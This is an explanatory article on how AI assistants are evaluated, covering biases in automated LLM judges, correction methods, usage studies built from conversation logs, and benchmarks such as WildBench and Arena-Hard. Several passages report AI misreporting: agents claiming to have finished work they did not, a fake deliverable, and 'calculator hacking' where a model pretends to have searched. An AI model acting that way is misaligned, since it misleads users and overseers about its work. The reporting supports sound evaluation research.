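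Automated judges usually understate the success rate when most answers are right, because they then have more right answers to reject. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that passes 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. This judge overstates success rates below 75% and understates those above. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal question answering, human raters accepted 72% of GPT-4o's answers and the automated judge accepted 62%. The judge sometimes rejected correct answers that gave too little detail.

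### Random and systematic error

If a judge makes the same kinds of mistakes at the same rates on every model's work, the reported differences between models shrink. On average, the reported gap is (t − f) times the true gap, where t is the share of successes the judge passes and f is the share of failures it passes. A judge that passes 90% of successes and 20% of failures would turn a 10-point lead into a 7-point lead. These errors make it harder to see which model is better, but they don't favour either one.

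A judge's systematic errors depend on whose work it is grading. They can widen, hide or reverse a gap between assistants, and rerunning the judge won't reveal them. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges and found two that gave nearly the same verdicts every time but strongly favoured answers in one position. One of them, Qwen 3 8B, favoured the same position in about 69% of comparisons, although each answer appeared equally often in both positions.

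The Remote Labor Index judge systematically passed more failures from newer models, and the same error occurs in programming. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) showed three AI judges 250 real software issues and the fixes that 35 agents wrote for them, then compared the judges' verdicts with the results of running each project's tests.

For the typical agent, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash each passed about 66% of the failed fixes, and GPT-6 Sol passed 40%. On the same issues, all three were more likely to pass a failed fix from an agent in the stronger half than one from the weaker half, by 21 to 26 percentage points. Tests can be wrong too, so some of these failed fixes may have been good. But Li found a similar pattern among four web-browsing agents whose work human experts had graded. All 15 automated evaluators were more lenient towards failures by the strongest agent and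 stricter towards those by the weakest.

A likely reason is that a capable model's failures look more like successes. A judge can only detect GPT-5.5's fake bathroom picture, for example, by opening the 3D file in the right program and inspecting the geometry. The Center for AI Safety points out that operating professional software is among the weakest skills of today's agents, so the judge has the same weakness as the models it grades.

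The newer models' setup may also have contributed, since they revised their drafts until the reviewing agent approved them or the budget ran out. Work that one AI reviewer has approved is probably more likely to pass another, whether or not a client would accept it.

### Favouring the family

Automated graders can also systematically favor work by models from their own family, an error called self-preference. Patwardhan and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5-based grader agreed less with experts on work by capable OpenAI models, which they link to self-preference. Experts also agree less with one another about the work of capable models, so some of the drop would happen with any grader. But the grader came closest to the experts' own level of agreement when grading other companies' models, which suggests a problem with how it grades OpenAI's. Agreement rates can't show whether it was too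 generous or too harsh.

An AI judge may prefer answers from its own model family because it is biased or because those answers are better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge. Qwen's answers won 62% of the support from a Qwen judge and 54% from judges in three other families, so the family advantage was about 8 percentage points. A simpler comparison between the Qwen judge's support for Qwen and its support for the other families would have put the advantage at 16 points. Across the four families, the advantage ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points and averaged 6.7.

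These were small open models from 2024, but newer evidence supports the same conclusion. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Telling the judges which model had written each answer slightly reduced the effect, so hiding the names is a weak safeguard. Familiar wording may be part of the cause. Awuni and colleagues found that judges could more easily predict text from their own model family, and accounting for this shrank the statistical effect of family by 61%.

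Some reported self-preference is poor judgment on hard questions. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrected for this by comparing each judge's behaviour with what would be expected from its general ability. The correction removed almost 99% of the measured self-preference on a set of maths problems. On MMLU, seven of 11 models still showed a significant preference for their own answers.

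### Length, polish and confident claims

Early AI judges had a reputation for favouring long answers, but this now depends on the judge. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdicts for any of their 21 judges, though they tried only one set of grading instructions. When Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) padded answers in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, five judges from 2026 rated the padded answers lower, whereas the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo rated them higher. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of the five judges favoured longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 favoured shorter ones. All five usually chose the longer answer when it was better because the shorter one was incomplete.

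Researchers measure the effect of style on automated graders by changing how an answer sounds without changing what it claims. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) used a model to rewrite wrong answers so they sounded like an expert who was absolutely certain, and to lay out maths solutions like a textbook without fixing their errors. If a grader then rates the new version higher, the style must be the reason.

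Lukassen and colleagues rewrote the better of two answers to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. This cut the accuracy of a typical typed decision model from 99% to 42%. Such models are a cheap kind of judge that returns probabilities instead of text. Tone also biased the ordinary AI judges from 2026. The rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, in which case some of the changed verdicts were reasonable.

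Evidence is mixed on whether an agent's confident claims mislead automated judges. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that say they have finished a job when they haven't. Given one real success and one falsely claimed success from a test of customer-service agents, no judge would have picked the real one more than 65% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Telling a judge exactly what the task required didn't help. But when Li randomly showed or withheld a coding agent's closing message, the message had no detectable effect on how many failures the judges passed. Judges may be misled more by work that looks finished than by the claim itself.

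The preference for polish matters most when a judge compares AI work with human work. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written literature reviews first. On overall usefulness, the automated judge gave the human reviews an Elo rating of 310 and GPT-5.2's reviews 2490, which implies that a human review would almost never win. The judge was a Qwen model, so it wasn't favouring its own family. A judge like this would greatly exaggerate how often models beat professionals on GDPval. It would distort a comparison between two models less, since both would benefit from its preference for polish.

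Human experts share some of these biases. Earlier research that Lukassen and colleagues cite found that fake references and rich formatting sway both people and AI judges, and GDPval's experts specifically praised Claude's formatting. If experts and an automated grader both favor polished slides, comparing their judgments won't reveal the bias. To detect it, someone would have to show both the same content in a plain version and a polished one.

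### Which remedies help?

Using judges from several companies, as Artificial Analysis does in GDPval-AA, reduces self-preference. If a judge gives its own model family a 6.7-point advantage and handles a third of that family's comparisons, the family keeps an advantage of about 2.2 points overall. Models from companies with no judge on the panel don't get this advantage. Awuni and colleagues found that the choice of panel changed 18.5% of pairwise outcomes compared with a balanced panel.

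A panel helps much less with mistakes that its members share. Lukassen and colleagues found that the same altered prompts tended to mislead very different judges. The judges in Li's coding study came from both OpenAI and Google, yet all of them were more lenient towards stronger agents.

Adjusting scores for length suits some tests better than others. Artificial Analysis does this for HealthBench, which makes sense because a longer reply has more chances to meet a rubric's criteria. But if a judge already marks down padding, the same adjustment could penalize thorough work twice.

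An automated judge needs tools to grade many deliverables, but having them isn't always enough. The Remote Labor Index judge had the applications but couldn't use them well enough. Tools help most when they replace an opinion with a definite check. In AutomationBench-AA, for example, models carry out office workflows across simulated business apps, and a program checks whether the right records have changed. This works for an updated customer record, but no program can check whether a client would like a logo.

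The other remedy is to have people grade a sample of the work and use their verdicts to correct the judge's score. With the same symbols as before, the corrected success rate is

s = (reported rate − f) / (t − f)

In the earlier example, this gives (17.5 − 12) / (100 − 12), which recovers the true 6.3%. A simpler method, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) analyses, subtracts the judge's average error on the human-graded sample. If the judge passes 17% of the sample and people pass 6%, its average error is 11 percentage points. If it passes 18% of all deliverables, the corrected figure is then 18 − 11 = 7%.

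It is hard to get enough human grades to correct an automated judge. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, narrowing the uncertainty to a range of 10 percentage points takes about 200 human grades. The Remote Labor Index has only 240 projects, so having people grade all of them would take little more work. For a model like GPT-5.5, using the judge could make the estimate less precise. With 100 human grades, the pass rate from those grades alone would have a standard error of about 2.4 points. Using the same grades to correct the judge would raise the standard error to at least 3.2 points, because the judge's false passes outnumber the real successes.

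The sample also has to come from the model being scored. Correcting GPT-5.5's score with the judge's error rate on earlier models would still have left it at about 15%. Using error rates from an older model can even make a comparison worse. Suppose two versions of a model both succeed half the time. The judge passes 90% of the successes from either version, but it also passes 40% of the old version's failures and 50% of the new version's. The raw scores are 65% and 70%, a false gain of five points. Correcting both scores with the old version's error rates gives 50% for the old version and (70 − 40) / (90 − 40) = 60% for the new one, which doubles the false gain to 10 points.

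This happened on a larger scale in Li's coding study, where reusing the previous version's correction raised the average error in comparisons from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case in which using a shared correction gave a confident but wrong answer about which model was better. He recommends measuring t − f separately for each model, and distrusting the correction if the result is small or differs between models. Having people grade both models' work on the same tasks avoids the problem, but then the judge adds little. With 80 such tasks, Li found that including its verdicts narrowed the uncertainty range by only about 5%.

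### What current graders are good enough for

A developer can reasonably use an automated grader to catch missing files, detect when a change has badly broken something, or choose which deliverables an expert should review first. Graders can also separate models that are far apart in performance. The Center for AI Safety considers its judge useful for tracking relative progress, and Li's judges ranked 35 agents, with success rates from 20% to 78%, in broadly the same order as the tests did.

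Automated graders are much less reliable for deciding whether a new version is better than the last. In eight of Li's 60 comparisons, the judge's scores indicated an improvement that the tests couldn't confirm. After one upgrade to an agent that used Claude Sonnet 4.5, the test results fell by 0.4 points, while the scores GPT-6 Sol gave it rose by 9.6.

People still need to grade a model's own output to support claims about how much work it can do or whether it matches professionals. For example, the 80% that OpenAI's chief economist quoted for the newest models is much weaker evidence if an automatic grader did the judging.

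## What do conversation logs show about how assistants are used?

GDPval started from job descriptions, but the companies that run assistants can study users' actual requests, because they keep logs of them. There are too many conversations for people to read, and they contain private details such as medical worries, business plans and other people's names. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore have AI models read the conversations and give human analysts only totals and summaries.

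### Grouping conversations with Clio

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic used a system of the same name to sort a million conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai by the task the user wanted done.

Suppose a plumber named Maria asks Claude for a polite email to a customer in Leeds who owes her £300. Clio first extracts facets, which are attributes of the conversation such as its language, number of turns or task. Software can count the turns, but a model has to describe the task. The model is instructed to omit private details, so it might write "draft a payment reminder" and leave out Maria, Leeds and the £300.

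Clio then converts each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The k-means algorithm sorts these embeddings into clusters. It starts with a set of centre points, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, and moves each centre to the average of its group. It repeats the last two steps until the clusters barely change. Maria's request would probably end up in a cluster with other requests about late invoices, even if they used different words.

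Next, a model reads a sample of conversations from each cluster and writes a title and summary, again without private details. Clio also arranges its thousands of clusters into broader groups, so an analyst can start at "writing" and narrow down to "payment reminders".

Clio uses two filters to remove clusters that might identify someone. The first drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. In the January 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) required at least 500 conversations and 250 accounts per cluster of requests. The second filter is a model that checks the summaries and deletes any cluster that still reveals something private. When Tamkin and colleagues audited a run on 5,000 conversations, they found no private information in the final clusters. This is encouraging, but one test can't guarantee privacy, and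 outside researchers have since studied how to extract private information from Clio (*CLIOPATRA*, 2026). Anthropic turns off both filters when it looks for abuse, and it can trace those results back to individual accounts.

To check Clio's accuracy, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations from a known list of categories. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations are probably harder to sort, because each artificial one was generated from a category, while real people change the subject.

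The size limits also prevent Clio from finding rare requests, however important they are. It is a cheap way to study common ones, since a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

### Sorting messages into set categories

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's main study, sorted messages into categories chosen in advance. It sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and June 2025. Software removed identifying details, and GPT-5 mini then classified each message using set questions, such as whether it was part of someone's job and which of 24 topics it belonged to. The input also included up to ten earlier messages, because a message like "10 more" can't be understood without context.

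A fixed list of topics makes it easy to compare one month with another, but it can't reveal a use that nobody thought to list. Clio, for example, found a cluster of people who wanted help interpreting dreams and altered states. OpenAI's list has no such topic, so those messages would be counted under a broader one.

The researchers checked the model's answers against those of human annotators on up to 149 messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations. These are the kappa scores, which correct for chance agreement:

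| Question | Two people | Model and the people's most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the message part of someone's job? | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Is the user asking, doing or expressing? | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| What is the topic? | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Was the user satisfied? | 0.20 | 0.14 |

The model was good at identifying whether a message was for work. It was less reliable on topics, mostly confusing requests for information with requests for practical guidance. People also find these hard to tell apart. For example, the Boston Marathon's qualifying times count as information, while a training plan to meet one of them counts as guidance. A gap of a few percentage points between the two categories therefore means little. The satisfaction scores are close to what chance would produce.

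Practical guidance, writing and seeking information made up about 77% of ChatGPT messages. The biggest change was in the share of messages sent for work, which fell from 47% in June 2024 to 27% a year later. The number of work messages still more than tripled, to 716 million a day, but other messages grew eightfold.

Chatterji and colleagues also divided messages by what the user wanted. About 49% were "asking" (seeking information or advice), 40% were "doing" (having ChatGPT produce something), and 11% only expressed a thought or feeling. Among work messages, doing made up 56% and asking 35%.

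### The picture in 2026

More than a billion people now use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). They are over twice as likely to have it do a task at work as outside work, where asking questions is still the most common use. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of active users write mainly in a language other than English. Six months after signing up, users had tried twice as many kinds of task as in their first month.

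Coding made up 35% of Claude.ai use in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*, compared with 4.2% of ChatGPT messages in the 2025 study. The two companies count differently, but that can't explain a gap this large. Between November 2025 and February 2026, personal requests rose from 35% to 42% of Claude.ai conversations, coursework fell from 19% to 12%, and work stayed at about 45%.

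In June 2026 Anthropic began to classify what each conversation produced. The new edition of its Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026) reports that explanations were the most common output, at 17% of conversations in its chat and Cowork products, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. Work conversations most often produced documents and reports (20%), while personal ones most often produced explanations (25%) and recommendations (22%).

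The mix also depends on the day. The personal share of chat and Cowork use rises from around 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, and tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A test built from one week's requests could therefore include unusually many tax questions.

### Estimating success and time saved

Besides sorting requests, Anthropic's reports estimate whether Claude completed the task and how much time it saved. Claude makes both estimates by reading an anonymised transcript and answering a question about it.

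For time, Claude estimates how long the task would take a person alone and how long it took the person and Claude together. The speed-up is

estimated time without AI / estimated time with AI

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) estimated that the average task would take about 90 minutes without help. The January 2026 report put the average at 3.1 hours without help and 15 minutes with Claude, a speed-up of about 12 times. The second report used almost the same questions on a larger, later sample, but the average time without help doubled in two months, which is a reason to treat both figures as rough.

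Anthropic's evidence for the time estimates is that they correlate with the time people took on software engineering tasks. Doubling every estimate would leave the correlation unchanged, so it doesn't show that the estimates are the right size.

The researchers compared Claude's verdicts on success with a human researcher's on a small set of Claude.ai transcripts. They used conversations whose users had sent feedback, because they had permission to read only those. Claude's verdicts matched the human ratings better when it was asked a simple question than when it was asked a detailed one. Anthropic calls the measures "directionally accurate" and warns against treating any of them as exact.

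Claude rated its own work as successful in 67% of Claude.ai conversations. The rate was 78% for everyday personal tasks and 61% for software development. It was 49% for requests through the API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. Some of the gap between Claude.ai and the API may come from the data, since Anthropic sees each API request as a single exchange, sometimes from the middle of a longer job.

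The success rate makes a big difference to the time saved. With the formula for trying a model once and redoing the task if it fails, the January figures give

15 + 0.33 × 186 ≈ 76 minutes

instead of 186, so the speed-up falls from 12 to about 2.4. Anthropic made a similar correction to its forecast for the US economy. Multiplying the time savings by the success rates lowered the predicted boost to annual productivity growth from 1.8 percentage points to 1.2 for Claude.ai use.

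Even 2.4 may be too high. In Zeinali and colleagues' comparison, experts who used Claude on GDPval tasks were only about 1.3 times as fast, though those tasks were different. A transcript doesn't record how long someone spends checking the answer afterwards, or whether they would have done the task at all without Claude. For example, if Claude writes a campsite comparison that would take a person three hours, it doesn't save three hours for someone who would otherwise have picked the first campsite on the list.

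METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do, applied the same ratio to programmers' sessions in *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026). It points out that when an agent starts a new session itself, the "user" messages in that session can come from a model. METR spot-checked 100 messages from its most advanced user and found no obvious cases of this, but sessions started by agents are becoming more common.

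People also choose which tasks to bring. Among API requests, the estimated success rate fell to 50% for tasks that would take a person about 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai, it fell more slowly and would reach 50% at about 19 hours if the trend continued. Claude.ai users can correct mistakes as they go, which probably helps, but they may also avoid giving Claude long tasks that they expect it to fail. Anthropic acknowledges that a better model might not raise the success rate, because people would bring it harder work.

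### How exams and GDPval compare with real use

The table shows the ChatGPT study's shares alongside the two kinds of test. The first four shares are from mid-2025, and the last two shares are averages over the study period. The last two columns are rough judgments.

| Request | Share of messages | Exam-style benchmarks | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance, including tutoring | 29% | Rare | Rare |
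| Writing and editing | 24% | Rare | Common, but mostly whole documents |
| Seeking information | 24% | Common, as questions with one right answer | Usually one step in a longer task |
| Images and other media | 7% | Rare | Some |
| Programming | 4% | Common | Some |
| Mathematical calculation | 3% | Very common | Usually one step in a longer task |

Exams most clearly overrepresent mathematics. Calculation is 3% of ChatGPT messages, and OpenAI's examples for the category include dividing 400,000 by 23 and converting miles, which are much easier than FrontierMath problems. But exams are more relevant to ordinary use than their format suggests, because requests for information and tutoring make up about a third of messages, and an assistant needs accurate knowledge to answer them. Exams don't test whether the explanation suits the person who asked. A 12-year-old and a nurse could ask the same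 question about the kidneys and need different answers.

GDPval covers only work, which was 27% of ChatGPT messages in June 2025 and about 45% of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026. Within work, its emphasis on documents matches what people do with Claude, but it represents smaller requests less well. About two-thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT are for changes to text the user already has, such as shortening a paragraph or translating a letter. OpenAI screened out GDPval submissions that looked like five-minute jobs, so it would have rejected many of these requests.

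GDPval tasks also take longer and involve less back-and-forth than typical conversations. A task takes an expert 6.7 hours on average, about twice Claude's estimate for a Claude.ai conversation, and the model gets one request with no follow-up messages. When people write a blog post with Claude in chat or Cowork, the median conversation has 13 rounds of back-and-forth. GDPval therefore doesn't test how well a model revises its work after feedback, such as a request to make a draft less formal and remove a joke.

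However, counting messages has its own bias, because a request for a recipe counts as much as a request for a contract. In Anthropic's June data, work conversations about building an app used more than three times the median number of tokens, while a typical explanation used about a fifth of the median. Real use would look more like GDPval than the table suggests if it were measured by effort or money. A developer should weight tests by messages or users to learn whether an assistant is useful to most people, and by the value of the work to learn its effect on the economy.

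### What the logs leave out

Conversation logs don't record what happens after the conversation ends. If ChatGPT suggests a way to fix a dripping tap, the user may say thanks and later find that it doesn't work. Users also stop replying both when an answer is perfect and when it is hopeless, so their silence doesn't show whether the answer helped.

Chatterji and colleagues tried to infer from a user's next message whether the user was satisfied. By July 2025, users seemed satisfied more than four times as often as they seemed dissatisfied, up from about three times in late 2024. The researchers then compared these labels with roughly 60,000 cases in which the user had also clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users who clicked thumbs-up were far more likely to seem satisfied than dissatisfied in their next message, while those who clicked thumbs-down were about equally likely to seem either.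 The method therefore fails to detect dissatisfaction in many users who clicked thumbs-down.

People who give up on an assistant also disappear from its logs, which can raise the measured success rate. Suppose 100 users each send the same number of requests, and half get good results 90% of the time while the other half get them 50% of the time. The overall success rate is 70%. If 40 of the less successful users leave, the rate rises to 83%, although the assistant hasn't improved. Anthropic's March 2026 report, as The Decoder describes it, found that experienced users have a success rate about four points higher than newcomers on comparable tasks. They may have learned to use Claude well, but part of the difference could also come from less successful users leaving.

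Surveying current users doesn't solve the problem. In Anthropic's 2026 survey, 86% of respondents said AI made their work faster, but the analysis left out anyone with fewer than five recent sessions.

Logs also can't show demand for things an assistant does badly. Images and other media grew from 2% of ChatGPT messages in July 2024 to just over 7% a year later, with a spike after OpenAI released a better image generator. Someone designing a test from the 2024 logs would have concluded that people had little interest in images. Logs may also understate demand for some kinds of research help today. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* reports that data analysis made up 33.7% of researchers' Claude sessions, although scientists in a survey considered coming up with ideas and gathering data more important to their results. They may prefer to do those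 tasks themselves, or Claude may not be much help with them.

Each company's logs also cover only its own products, and often only some of them. Technical help fell from 12% to about 5% of ChatGPT messages in a year. Chatterji and colleagues suggest this may be because programmers moved to coding agents and other tools outside ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, updated in October 2026, leaves out business accounts and its coding agent Codex, so it probably understates business and technical use. The 2025 study also excluded under-18s, deleted conversations and people who hadn't logged in. About 10% of messages from the remaining adults were requests for tutoring, and the true share is probably higher because under-18s were left out.

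### Who controls the data

The companies hold the conversations and decide what to publish about them. Tamkin and colleagues list competition among the reasons for keeping usage data private, because rivals could use the data to learn about a company's customers. Outsiders can download and freely reuse the totals behind OpenAI's charts, but they cannot download the messages. OpenAI has also not published the prompt for its satisfaction measure. In 2026, Anthropic ran a pilot in which three outside research groups designed their own studies of aggregate Claude data, though they still depended on Anthropic's tools to get results.

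Anyone can check this work using public collections of conversations. WildChat contains conversations with an independent chatbot that ran on OpenAI's models and was free to people who agreed to share what they typed. Chatterji and colleagues ran their classifiers on 100,000 WildChat messages and released the results, so other researchers can see how the categories apply to real messages. Researchers have also used WildChat to build benchmarks.

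WildChat's users were not typical, however. When Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on public collections of conversations, they found that WildChat had many requests to write prompts for image generators. LMSYS-Chat-1M, which comes from a site where people try out different models, had more conversations that tested what the models could do. Coding was common in both, as it was on Claude.ai. People who seek out a free chatbot are likely to be more interested in AI than most. If they know that strangers will read their messages, they may also avoid private subjects, such as a divorce.

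## How are logged conversations turned into a score?

Researchers can turn WildChat's public conversations into a test that anyone can run. In *WildBench* (2024), Lin, Deng and colleagues chose 1,024 requests from over a million logged conversations and had an AI model grade assistants' answers to them.

The researchers first removed requests of fewer than ten tokens or more than 3,000, conversations with more than five turns, and anything toxic or not in English. They also removed near-duplicates and kept only one conversation per device. Three AI models then rated the difficulty of the remaining tasks, and the researchers dropped those that all three rated easy. They drew 1,500 tasks from the rest, keeping roughly WildChat's original mix of categories, and human reviewers removed the nonsensical ones.

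A logged request has no answer key, so GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus drafted a checklist of five to ten questions for each task, and people reviewed it.

### One essay, two scores

One user asked for an essay on how the G20 summit affects the world economy and on the role of young people in shaping the future. It had to be poetic, exceed 1,200 words, and include plenty of data and some ancient Indian history. The checklist has a question for each of these requirements and another on whether the structure is clear.

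WB-Score grades a single answer. GPT-4-Turbo works through the checklist, lists the essay's strengths and weaknesses, and gives it a mark S from 1 to 10. The score is then

(S − 5) × 2

so a borderline answer gets 0 and a perfect one gets 10. If an essay reads well but leaves out the Indian history, the judge might give it a 7, for a score of 4. The published leaderboard appears to multiply these scores by ten. Grading a model on all the tasks takes about ten minutes and costs $5.

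WB-Reward instead compares the essay with essays by three baseline models: GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 2 70B. The essay gets 1 point if it is much better than a baseline's, 0.5 if it is slightly better, 0 for a tie, −0.5 if it is slightly worse and −1 if it is much worse. An essay that is slightly worse than GPT-4-Turbo's, slightly better than Haiku's and much better than Llama's gets an average of (−0.5 + 0.5 + 1) / 3, or 0.33.

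Because AI judges at the time tended to favour long answers, Lin and colleagues added a length rule. If the winner's answer is more than K characters longer than the loser's, a slight win counts as a tie. If K is 500, an essay 900 characters longer than Haiku's would lose its half point, and its score would fall to 0.17.

That could be unfair here. If Haiku's essay had 1,100 words and the other had 1,250, the user would have asked for the extra 900 or so characters. The rule also made little difference overall, raising WB-Reward's correlation with human votes across 14 models only from 0.973 to 0.976.

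Arena-Hard, a similar test with 500 prompts, uses a statistical correction to estimate and remove the influence of an answer's length and formatting on the judge. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), Li, Chiang and colleagues told Llama 3.1 70B to answer in more detail. Its score rose from 44.5 to 53.5 without the correction, but fell from 41.7 to 39.8 with it.

### Votes between anonymous answers

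Both tests use votes from Chatbot Arena (Arena) to check their scores. Arena is a public website where a visitor types any request and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one of the models, calling a tie or rejecting both. The site picks the models, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains, and reveals their names only after the vote, so visitors can't judge them by reputation.

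*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reported about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in the site's first nine months. By the time *The Leaderboard Illusion* came out in 2025, the site had collected more than 3 million votes. Like GDPval-AA, Arena shows closely matched models together more often. It converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the same curve as Elo.

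### What a correlation of 0.98 leaves open

Lin and colleagues compared their scores with Arena's ratings for difficult English prompts. The correlation was 0.98 for WB-Reward and 0.95 for WB-Score, but these figures come from only six models:

| Model | Arena rating | WB-Reward (no length rule) | WB-Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 1251 | 34.6 | 64.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1232 | 20.1 | 63.1 |
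| Llama 3 70B | 1213 | 21.0 | 60.4 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1187 | 7.2 | 55.5 |
| Mistral Large | 1158 | −10.5 | 54.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1144 | −14.6 | 45.7 |

WB-Reward has a higher correlation with Arena than WB-Score does, even though WB-Score ranks all six models in Arena's order and WB-Reward wrongly puts Llama 3 70B ahead of Claude 3 Opus. A correlation depends mostly on the large gaps, such as the one between GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 3 8B, but a developer choosing between two versions of a model cares about the small ones. Six models are also too few to estimate a correlation precisely. The 95% interval around WB-Score's correlation runs from about 0.64 to nearly 1.

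Adding weaker models doesn't solve this. In the full set of 14, the best model would be expected to beat the worst 83% of the time on Arena, counting ties as half a win. Almost any sensible test can tell those two apart. Even average answer length had a correlation of 0.55 with Arena rating.

Li and colleagues found that MT-Bench, an older test with 80 handwritten tasks, ranked 20 models much as Arena did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Despite this high correlation, its scores were so uncertain that it could confidently separate only 23% of model pairs, compared with 87% for Arena-Hard.

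Even perfect agreement with Arena wouldn't show that a test measures helpfulness. Visitors vote once they have read the answers, usually after a single exchange, so their votes, like conversation logs, don't reflect what happens afterwards. Chiang and colleagues found that the votes agreed well with experts' ratings, so visitors aren't choosing at random, but the experts hadn't seen how the advice turned out either. Developers can also tune their models to win votes.

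### What filtering removes

To build Arena-Hard, Li and colleagues started with 200,000 prompts from Arena. They removed duplicates, conversations with more than one turn and anything not in English. GPT-4-Turbo then checked each prompt for seven qualities, including specificity, domain knowledge, problem-solving and technical accuracy, and a prompt needed at least six to be kept. A request for help with a difficult message to a sister would be unlikely to pass.

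Lin and colleagues report that coding and debugging make up more than 57% of the resulting test, whereas Chatterji and colleagues found that programming made up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages. The filter may not be the only cause of the difference, because Arena's visitors probably write more code than most people. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that their seven qualities may favour technical prompts.

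WildBench stays closer to its users' mix of topics, but its filters also change the sample. Its requests average 979 characters, and one like "make it shorter" has too few tokens to be included. The English-only rule excludes the main languages of more than half of ChatGPT's active users.

Li and colleagues built two tests of 250 prompts each from WildChat, one filtered and one random. The filtered test had a rank correlation of 0.92 with Arena, compared with only 0.46 for the random test. Most models can handle the easy requests in a random sample, so chance and the judge's quirks have more influence on the order. But the lack of a clear winner is useful to someone who mostly makes easy requests, because it means the choice of model may not matter much. A filtered test is better for finding the strongest model than for measuring how well an assistant serves its typical user.

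### Replaying recent conversations

OpenAI has a newer method that keeps the ordinary requests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a user's message. An unreleased model writes the next reply. Automated graders estimate how often the new model misbehaves, for example by deceiving the user about which tools it used. After the release, the same graders read real conversations with the model so the researchers can check their forecasts.

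The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. In 13 cases, the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replays correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts predicted it in seven.

The forecasts of exact rates were weaker. For GPT-5.4, they did about as well overall as assuming that each rate would stay the same. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many.

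Replays are also harder for models to recognise as tests than ordinary evaluations are. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 labelled about 5% of both real and replayed conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conversations from standard evaluations. Outsiders can run replays with the public WildChat dataset, but the average forecast was then off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent ChatGPT conversations.

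Williams and colleagues measured misbehaviour, but a developer could use the same replies to measure helpfulness by giving the graders a checklist. The rest of the logged conversation is harder to use, because the user was responding to the old model's reply. Suppose a user asked the old model for a packing list for Norway and then wrote "you forgot a raincoat". If the new model's list includes a raincoat, the complaint no longer makes sense, and counting it would penalise the better answer. This is a counterfactual problem, because nobody knows how the user would have responded to the new reply.

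Replays avoid the worst of this problem by stopping after one reply. But the user wrote the earlier messages in response to an older model, as in the WildBench tasks with a conversation history. Williams and colleagues estimated the effect by having GPT-5.4 continue both its own conversations and those of GPT-5.2, and found a modest difference. Most of their largest forecast errors came from differences between the test setup and the real product. Without those differences, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. That is reassuring for forecasts of misbehaviour rates, but helpfulness may depend more on what happens over several turns.

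A developer could have another AI model play the user and continue the conversation. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, points out that this introduces errors, because a person is much harder to simulate than a computer. Cursor makes an AI programming tool and tests new versions on real users.

### Reading the user's next message

In an A/B test, a company randomly gives each user one of two versions of an assistant. Users respond to each version's own replies, which solves the counterfactual problem. The company still has to work out from those responses whether users were satisfied.

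*Reading Between the Lines* (2025) gives rules for judging satisfaction from programmers' messages. A programmer who thanks the assistant or moves smoothly to the next step counts as satisfied, and one who points out a flaw counts as unsatisfied. If the programmer pastes in an error message without comment, the rules treat satisfaction as impossible to judge. Cursor also has a model read the messages, but Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, treat a pasted error trace as a reliable sign of failure. The two approaches could therefore give the same assistant different satisfaction rates.

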